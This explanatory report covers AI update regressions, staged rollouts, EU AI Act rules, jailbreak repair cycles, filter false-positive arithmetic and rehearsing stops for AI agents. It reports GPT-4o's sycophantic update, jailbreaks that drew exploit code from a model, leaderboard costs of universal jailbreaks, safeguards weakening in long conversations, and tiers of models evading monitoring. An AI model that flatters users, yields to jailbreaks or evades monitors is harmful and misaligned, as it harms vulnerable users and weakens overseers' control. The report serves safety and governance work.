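Suppose the old version of a system solves 900 of 1,000 test tasks. The new version solves 60 of the 100 tasks that the old one failed, but fails 40 of the 900 that the old one solved. It therefore solves 920 tasks in total (900 + 60 − 40).

The average rises by two percentage points and the number of errors falls from 100 to 80, but half of those 80 errors are new. You can't tell this from the total of 920, which would be the same if the new version had fixed 20 tasks and broken none, or fixed all 100 and broken 80.

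Researchers call a task that goes from right to wrong a *negative flip*, and they measure flips in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on image recognition, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of tasks, which gives 4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of tasks that the old version solved, which gives 4.4%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which is 50%. A developer that publishes a "flip rate" should specify which measure it used.

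The average also hides who is harmed by the update. If the system is Company B's CV-ranking product, 100 of the test CVs might be in French and 900 in Dutch or English. The old version might be right on 90% of each group. If all 40 breakages are French CVs, accuracy on those falls to 50%, while accuracy on the others rises to almost 97%. B could truthfully say that the update improved overall accuracy, even though it made the product worse for French-speaking applicants.

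Even if an update's new failures fall evenly across groups, a new failure may do more harm than a repair does good. Customers learn where a system is weak and check its work there, but they have usually stopped checking the tasks that always worked, so they are less likely to catch a new failure in those tasks.

### What researchers have found

A small change to a model can cause negative flips, where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in language-classification models after the slightest changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that they were more common when the new language model was only a little better than the old one. The paper also tested an adapter, a small trained add-on, as a remedy. On one multiple-choice task, where average accuracy barely rose between Llama 1 and Llama 2, the adapter cut the flip rate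 from about 10% to 6%. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, where the gain was large, the adapter raised the rate slightly.

Xu and Wu (2026) report the most detailed results on commercial models in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked each of three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 public test questions, asking every question 50 times because a model's answers vary. They counted a question as regressed only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

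From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, but 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks regressed. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring forgave small formatting errors. Those errors matter mainly to programs that read the output directly. Sol also used about 36% more text per request on these tasks, so an update can change a customer's bill as well as the quality of the results.

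Few companies can run every test 50 times, but a single run is a poor substitute. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each model, the answer changed from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 regressions they had established. It also changed from right to wrong in 88 cases where the full data did not establish a regression.

These rates may overstate what happens in everyday work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. But the general pattern holds elsewhere. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared older and newer versions of two small open models on 2,000 questions. In each case, performance got reliably worse on about one question in ten, while the average rose slightly.

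A rule against all regressions would have blocked every update that Xu and Wu studied. Developers therefore have to decide which regressions they can accept, and knowing in advance where regressions will occur would help. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would let a company send risky cases back to the old version. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of disagreement between the versions more often added useful information. No sign was best for every update, and some of the code results are based on as few as ten flips. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so A could use it but B could not.

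### Releasing an update step by step

Before B moves its product to a newer model from A, it should write down the requirements the product must still meet. Chishti and colleagues call such requirements production contracts, and they test each type of risk separately so that a gain in one cannot offset a loss in another. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce correctly formatted data, and commit no security violations. They acknowledge setting the thresholds in their own experiment by intuition. Even a result of "no violations" should be reported with the number of tests, since 50 tests without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 6%.

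B then runs both versions several times on the same fixed tests. People read every case that went from right to wrong and look for a common feature, such as language or type of job. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns automated control systems, recommends replaying recorded faults at every update and judging whether the response works, not whether its wording matches the old response. It predicts that broken output formats will be more common than worse reasoning and easier to detect, so B can check the format first. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new version can lose resistance to attacks that the old one had, so B should also repeat its tests with deliberate attacks.

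Next, B runs the new version beside the old one on real CVs, while recruiters see only the old version's rankings. This roughly doubles the computing cost, but it exposes the new version to kinds of CVs that nobody thought to include in the tests. If the product also emails applicants, B must stop the new version from sending emails, or applicants will get two replies.

After that, a small share of customers can start using the new version. B should switch whole vacancies at a time, because applicants for the same job need scores from the same version. A small release limits the harm, but it reveals rare faults slowly. Suppose the product ranks 50,000 CVs a day and a fault affects one CV in 10,000. If 1% of CVs go to the new version, the fault has about a 5% chance of occurring on a given day. If half of them do, the chance is over 90%. B should therefore widen the release in stages and wait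 at each one.

B has to set its stopping rules before the release begins, because staff who choose the limits after seeing the figures will be tempted to explain away bad results, especially if a launch date has been set. B might stop the release if accuracy for any language falls by more than three points, if the first 1,000 CVs contain five serious failures instead of the usual one, or if two experienced reviewers independently dislike what they see. The rules should name the person who can order the stop.

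B can roll back only if it has kept the old model, prompt, filters and tool settings together, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. B also needs A to keep the old model available, and B's staff should practise the switch. Rolling back protects future applicants, but B still has to find the people the new version ranked wrongly.

Developers should tell customers about a change early enough for them to run their own tests before it takes effect. The notice should include the date of the change, what will change, the known regressions, and how to return to the old version.

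### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

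OpenAI trains its updates by rewarding responses that do well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

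The tests before launch showed few signs of a problem. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without real users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its launch tests measured it. It decided to launch the update based on the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

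Those figures were less independent than they looked. Training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, and the A/B test then measured whether users were pleased, so a model that flattered users would do well in both.

OpenAI could have treated the testers' vague doubt as a reason to run another test. Running both versions on a few hundred prompts in which users state false beliefs or bad plans would probably have shown the difference within days. OpenAI could hardly cancel a launch over every such doubt, because experienced testers will probably dislike something about most new versions.

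The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a rollout over two weeks would have exposed far fewer of them.

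OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and try some updates first on volunteers. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Since then, its stated policy has been to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

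### Claude Code, spring 2026

The three changes that made Anthropic's programming tool worse in 2026 got past the company's checks for different reasons. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had correctly shown that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained the change. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. But Anthropic had misjudged what people wanted, and it reversed the decision on 7 April in response to complaints.

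The second change, on 26 March, should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle and partly because two unrelated experiments obscured it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Tests that start every task in a fresh session cannot detect this kind of fault, so developers also need tests that resume a session after more than an hour.

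On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop this small is easy to miss. If a pass rate falls from 70% to 67%, a developer must test each version on about 3,750 separate tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, though fewer are needed if both versions attempt the same tasks.

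InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw varied with when and how they used the tool, so the complaints looked inconsistent, as they had in August 2025. Anthropic now intends to have more staff use the same version as the public and to run broad tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also intends to use a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the tool less intelligent.

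### When an update restarts approval

Before B can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the AI Act's requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For hiring products, B does this assessment itself, without an outside body. The 2026 amendments also changed Article 43, so B should check the wording against the amending regulation.

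Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 is broader, since it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Read literally, it would cover much routine maintenance. The Article 3(23) definition should prevail, and it leaves B free to fix a bug in how the product reads dates, provided that the fix does not affect compliance.

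Many updates are harder to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical retailer that extends a hiring tool to internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to count as substantial. CERRE is less sure about regular retraining on recent applications, a lower cut-off for the shortlist, or a vendor's switch to a newer underlying model. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines when CERRE wrote in June 2026.

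A provider can affect whether a change counts as a substantial modification by planning it in advance. Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For other systems, the words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition have a similar effect. B should not be able to treat every replacement as planned just by writing that it "may replace the model from time to time", because B cannot have assessed the effects of a change it has not described.

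In the United States, the FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce them, and how they will affect benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The main difference is that B would assess its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan first.

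A plan for replacing the model in B's product could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Permitted change** | A newer general-purpose model from A, for the same purpose and the same three languages |
| **Tests** | 3,000 CVs with known answers, run five times on each version; people review every negative flip |
| **Limits** | Accuracy of at least the declared 85%; no fall of more than three points for any language, sex or age group |
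| **Release** | Two weeks beside the old version, then 5%, 25% and 100% of employers, with two weeks at each of the first two stages |
| **Rollback** | Within four hours, on the order of a named manager; the old model stays available for 90 days |
| **Notice** | 30 days, with test results for each group |
| **Outside the plan** | Video analysis, internal promotions, a new language, or any result beyond the limits |

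If an update falls outside the plan, B has to stop and decide whether the update needs a new conformity assessment. The limits also depend on the test set, because in a group of only 50 CVs, two more wrong answers lower the score by four points.

An update can comply with its plan and still cause problems in other systems that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and passes its scores to a ward alarm from another vendor. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm sets its thresholds from those scores, so it may start to perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The first vendor's plan should therefore include warning everyone whose systems use its scores.

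### Frequent updates and pinned versions

Customers can avoid unexpected changes by *pinning* a version, which means using a specific release of a model until they choose to move. B should arrange this in its contract with A. But known faults stay in a pinned version. Frequent updates remove them sooner and leave the developer with fewer versions to monitor and repair. Customers who pin a version may also put off testing a newer one until the developer retires theirs, and then have to move in a hurry.

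Xu and Wu's results offer some support for skipping versions. Of their knowledge questions, 13.2% reliably changed for better or worse between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 12.0% changed between GPT-5.5 and Sol. A direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol changed only 15.6%, because some changes cancelled out. A customer that skipped GPT-5.5 would have had one round of disruption instead of two. But it would have missed GPT-5.5, the best of the three models at mathematics, which solved 53.0% of those problems compared with Sol's 48.9%.

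Pinning a model version usually holds less of the system constant than customers assume. The faults that worsened Claude in August 2025 were in the serving infrastructure, so pinning the model would not have prevented them. B therefore still needs its nightly test. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule, under which a company would suspend any affected AI agent as soon as the provider released a new model version, and reinstate it only after fresh validation. That may be right for a system that could injure someone, but it could leave B without a product for days unless A gave notice and kept both versions running while B tested.

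Frequent updates, released in stages, make more sense for a consumer chatbot, because most users cannot test versions themselves and they benefit from quick repairs. In hiring and medicine, an unannounced change can alter decisions about thousands of people, so customers should be able to stay on a chosen version until a fixed end date, with enough time to compare it to the next one. The developer should apply urgent security repairs to these older versions without waiting for that date, change as little else as possible, and tell customers the same day.

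## Keeping safeguards effective as misuse changes

A safeguard can stop working even if the developer changes nothing, because people keep looking for ways around it. An attacker who fails will try something else, share whatever works, and concentrate on whatever the developer has defended least. Ordinary drift is not deliberate in this way. For example, applicants may start sending blurry scans without intending to confuse the software.

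Test results therefore go out of date faster for attacks than for accidents. In the calendar example, the best attack on Company A's biological weapons filter had worked once in 200 attempts before release. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then study and improve the attempt that worked, and others can copy it. By July in the example, a new jailbreak worked four times in ten.

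Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's text, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" throughout the model's lifecycle, taking into account how the signatory releases the model. The measure sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", which in practice depends on the signatory's own criteria for acceptable risk. An inspector can check the Model Report, which under Measure 7.3 must describe every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations. The inspector should also ask when testers last attacked the safeguards, and how much time and access they had.

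### The repair cycle

Developers usually combine several safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, running *classifiers* (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers), and reviewing suspicious accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that these safeguards can become less effective as attackers find new methods, and lists ongoing monitoring among the ways to test them.

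The repair cycle starts with collecting reports from users, staff and outside testers. A *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find, serves as maintenance if it stays open after release. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 accepts *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, but only from researchers the company has selected, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. Everyone else still needs a way to report weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls effective reporting channels a matter of public safety. A month with few reports is weak evidence of strong safeguards, since the rewards may be too low to attract skilled researchers.

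The developer then reproduces the attack on the live system, ranks it by the harm it could do, and repairs the weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such repair. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

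When Anthropic gave the same task to other models, every one it tried could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It therefore considered the jailbreak minor. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has proposed four criteria for ranking such findings:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
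- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can obtain it

On these criteria, the July jailbreak of A's filter would rank high for ease of use. Its rank for capability would depend on whether the answers it produced went beyond what a weaker model or a textbook provides. A common scale would help governments and developers agree on what is urgent. But the companies drafting this scale will also use it to judge their own failures, so outsiders should score the serious cases too.

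Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the one technique, so a developer also has to test variations on it. However, the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Anthropic does not give a figure for the increase.

To measure this cost, a developer needs a fixed set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. The index gives more weight to correct refusals. A developer should also look at the two rates separately. Suppose a repair raises correct refusals from 90% to 96% but lowers answers to harmless requests from 95% to 88%. If correct refusals count double, the weighted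 average rises from 91.7 to 93.3, even though the system now refuses more than twice as many harmless requests.

The developer should also keep every attack that has worked and rerun them all against each new version, because a repair can reopen an old weakness. Someone other than the repair team should check the result. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The check on GPT-5.5 was less complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. A developer should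 keep such a repair on its list of open problems until someone has confirmed that it works.

Finally, the developer records when it received the report, reproduced the attack, installed the repair and checked that it worked. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity". A company could keep that promise and still respond slowly, because the promise doesn't cover the time spent confirming severity. The record should therefore start when the company receives the first report.

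### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help causing serious harm. A filter catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations.

Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of flags that are correct: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

The filter wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Real attempts in the filter example are ten times rarer, at one in 100,000 conversations.

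Whether 10,000 false flags a day are tolerable depends on how the developer responds to them. Refusing to answer one question is a nuisance, but closing an account or calling the police on evidence that is wrong 99 times in 100 would be indefensible.

A second stage applies a slower, more accurate check to only the flagged conversations. Suppose it recognises 90% of the real attempts and clears 99% of the false flags. About 86 real attempts and 100 innocent conversations would remain, so 46% of the remaining flags would be correct. At ten minutes each, checking them would take human reviewers about 31 hours a day, which is full-time work for four people. Reading all 10,095 original flags at that pace would take more than 200 full-time reviewers.

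However, the system now misses 14 or 15 attempts a day instead of 5, because the second stage wrongly clears some real attempts and cannot recover those the first stage missed. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to wrongly flag toxicologists' legitimate requests, the second will clear far fewer of the false flags.

OpenAI uses human review where the consequences are serious. When its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for any adult who has nominated someone to be told if that adult may be in danger. The Frontier Model Forum considers people, for now, better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but notes that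 human review is slow and intrudes on privacy.

The number of flags is a poor guide to whether the filter still works. If a new jailbreak cut the number of real attempts the filter catches from 95 to 40 a day, daily flags would fall from about 10,095 to 10,040. The total would typically vary by about 100 from one day to the next by chance, so nobody would notice the drop. The developer has to keep attacking its own filter to check that it still works.

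### Whether safeguards are getting stronger

The best evidence of improvement comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025. AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak that made a model answer almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. They took 10 minutes with one leading model, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours with another released six months later, for which they had to develop a new attack. AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

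The comparison involves two unnamed models and one subject, biological misuse, which developers guard against unusually well. If the models came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than the passage of time. The result shows that a developer can make its safeguards much harder to defeat, but not that most developers have. AISI found much less progress outside biology and for some developers' models. More capable models were hardly more robust, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. AISI attributes robustness mainly to the effort a company puts into its defences.

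FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measured differences between developers more directly in July 2026. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, then ran them against four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber threats. The figures below come from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

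| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The costs are based on an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools and is not very persistent. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that a model is not certified secure just because the test found no universal jailbreak for it. The caution was justified, since AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak has gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

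If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another, so even the strongest safeguards protect the public only partly. But defending the most capable models well can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

Developers' own descriptions are less useful for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card calls the model's safeguards the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". That may well be true, but AISI still defeated them in six hours. Independent measurements may become scarcer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports in September that AISI would not get access to new models from either company.

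### Long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Tests made up of single questions cannot detect this, so developers need to test the same request early and late in a conversation and report the results by conversation length.

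A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and introduce parental controls. By October, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures, and it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on it. That is encouraging for such a hard test, but it is the company's own estimate, and a failure rate of up to one in twenty would still be serious in conversations about suicide.

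Danger can also emerge across separate conversations that each look harmless alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk that the model can consult later. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI also trained the model to recognise warning signs that build up within one conversation. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses "improved by 50%". OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

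OpenAI also checked for side effects and found that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistake could make the model wrongly treat someone as dangerous or suicidal in a later conversation, so a developer that keeps such summaries should give people a way to correct them.

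Other developers can use the same kind of information. The Frontier Model Forum says that detection systems can analyse conversation history and a user's past interactions, among other things.

### Openly released weights

All these repairs depend on the developer running the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one, so a "recall" under the Code would achieve little once copies had spread. According to AISI, users can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filters.

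Open models are also matching the dangerous abilities of closed models sooner. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Defenders of open release reply that permanence also protects users. If Company B ran an open model on its own servers, A could not silently replace it, and applicants' CVs would never have to leave B. Outside researchers can study the weights and repair faults that the original developer ignores. Closed models are not always better defended. AISI could defeat the safeguards of some closed models about as quickly as those of open models, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to Grok 4.5 would cost only $24. Defenders of open release would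 judge an open model by how much harm it adds to what people can already do with other tools.

That argument is good for models whose abilities are already widely available, but much weaker for a model that can do something dangerous that no other available model can. The developer of a badly defended closed model can still improve its safeguards after release, and FAR.AI believes that known methods would fix every weakness it found. A developer that has published the weights cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

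A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do most of its safety work before release. It should test the model with the safeguards removed, because someone will remove them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI sees early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it is not yet clear how well it works, and users may be able to supply the missing knowledge later. The developer can also offer the model only through its own service at first, run a bounty program during that time, and publish the weights once it has learned enough from the attacks. The Code lists this kind of delay as an example of a safeguard.

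After release, the developer can still take reports, warn users and publish corrected versions. It can also offer filters for others to install, as Meta does with Llama Guard and Google with ShieldGemma. It should contact the large hosting companies first, since each can switch all its customers to the corrected version at once. A licence that forbids harmful uses gives the developer grounds to act against a company that breaks it, but is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

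## Keeping the ability to correct, restrict and stop a system

A developer that hosts its own model can change its settings, remove its tools or switch it off, but it cannot do this to copies that others have downloaded. Even hosting a model does not guarantee control. Someone must notice the problem, have the authority to order a stop, have a working way to stop the system, act in time, and reach every running copy. Any of these can fail while the others work, so a developer should test each one separately.

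Suppose Company B adds an agent to its hiring product. An agent carries out a task by taking many actions in a row, usually without asking a person before each one. B's agent emails applicants, books interviews and updates employers' calendars. One night it starts rejecting people who have already accepted an interview.

| What B needs | How to rehearse it | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Phone the person on duty at 3 a.m. with an invented alert and ask her to order a stop | She looks for a manager to approve it while the emails keep going out |
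| **Sight** | Have a test agent send a forbidden but harmless email, and time how long it takes until a person knows | An applicant or employer notices before B does |
| **Means** | Stop a busy test agent, then try to use its passwords and access keys | The screen reads "stopped", but the keys still work |
| **Time** | Measure from the first forbidden action to the agent's last action | B knows when staff opened the alert but not when the agent stopped |
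| **Reach** | Have a colleague start extra copies without telling the responders, then count how many are still running after the stop | Another copy turns up days later |

B should rehearse stopping the system on a test version with invented applicants, and repeat the rehearsal after any change of staff, tools or suppliers. A stop that worked before may fail because the engineer who knew the procedure has left or a new tool uses a different key.

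B often doesn't need to switch everything off. It could make the agent ask before sending each email, remove its access to email but let it keep booking interviews, return it to the previous version, or pause it for one employer. B should rehearse these milder measures too, since staff who have only one drastic option will hesitate to use it.

### What laws and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For B's product, the article applies from 2 December 2027.

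A sudden halt can be unsafe. If B's agent stops halfway through a booking, an applicant may end up with two appointments or none. To stop safely, the agent would finish or cancel the current booking and give the recruiter a list of the bookings it had not reached.

Article 14 gives overseers the means to stop a system, and Article 26 requires employers such as Company C to choose overseers with the authority to do so. Neither article sets a time limit for a stop or expressly requires it to reach every copy of the system. C's recruiter could stop the system for C's own vacancies while the same fault continued at forty other employers.

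The circuit breakers and one-click control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document, come closer to covering speed and reach. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a preset limit, such as 200 rejections in ten minutes. One-click control lets a person stop the system with a single command. An inspector should ask which copies of the system that command stops and who may give it.

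The framework suggests these measures for extreme situations, and B's mistaken rejections are not extreme. The rejections would fall under NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is worded more broadly. It recommends having mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate any system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and making clear who is responsible for using them.

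OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control as risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", including autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection. In Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion.

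OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. The tiers measure how hard a model would be to control, but not how quickly OpenAI's staff could stop it. Even a Tier 1 model could do a lot of damage if nobody on duty was allowed to switch it off.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents. The separation is useful because a person may be able to watch an agent closely but not interrupt it. The paper also points out that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. A deployer's agent might use a developer's model, a cloud company's servers and another company's calendar, so the deployer should find out which of the three could cut the agent off if the deployer's own stop mechanism failed.

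### How many actions a delay allows

Suppose B's agent takes 30 actions a minute. B needs 10 minutes to detect a fault, 20 to decide what to do and 5 to revoke the agent's access. Before it stops, the agent takes

30 × (10 + 20 + 5) = 1,050 actions

A hundred agents with the same fault take 105,000.

| Change | Total delay | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35 minutes | 1,050 | 105,000 |
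| **Revoke access in 1 minute instead of 5** | 31 minutes | 930 | 93,000 |
| **Detect in 2 minutes instead of 10** | 27 minutes | 810 | 81,000 |
| **Decide in 5 minutes instead of 20** | 20 minutes | 600 | 60,000 |
| **Stop automatically on detection** | 15 minutes | 450 | 45,000 |
| **Automatic stop, with faster detection and revocation** | 3 minutes | 90 | 9,000 |

The delay in deciding to stop the agent takes the least effort to shorten. B can shorten it by writing down who may stop the agent and under what conditions, and by practising the decision, which takes a few hours of staff time. Faster detection prevents about half as many actions as a faster decision, and it requires software that checks the agents continuously.

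An automatic stop removes the decision altogether, but it will sometimes interrupt an agent that is doing nothing wrong. Let H be the average harm an agent does while a person decides, F the cost of a false stop, and p the share of alarms that are real. An automatic stop is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + H)

If 20 minutes of wrong rejections cost €100,000 and a false stop costs €500 in delayed bookings, the automatic stop breaks even when about one alarm in 200 is real. If a false stop costs €50,000, one alarm in three must be real. B should therefore automate brief stops that it can easily reverse, and leave the decision to a person when stopping would itself do serious damage.

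False stops can add up quickly. If a hundred agents working day and night take 4.32 million actions a day, a monitor that wrongly stops one action in 100,000 would interrupt them about 43 times a day. Staff might soon approve every restart without reviewing it.

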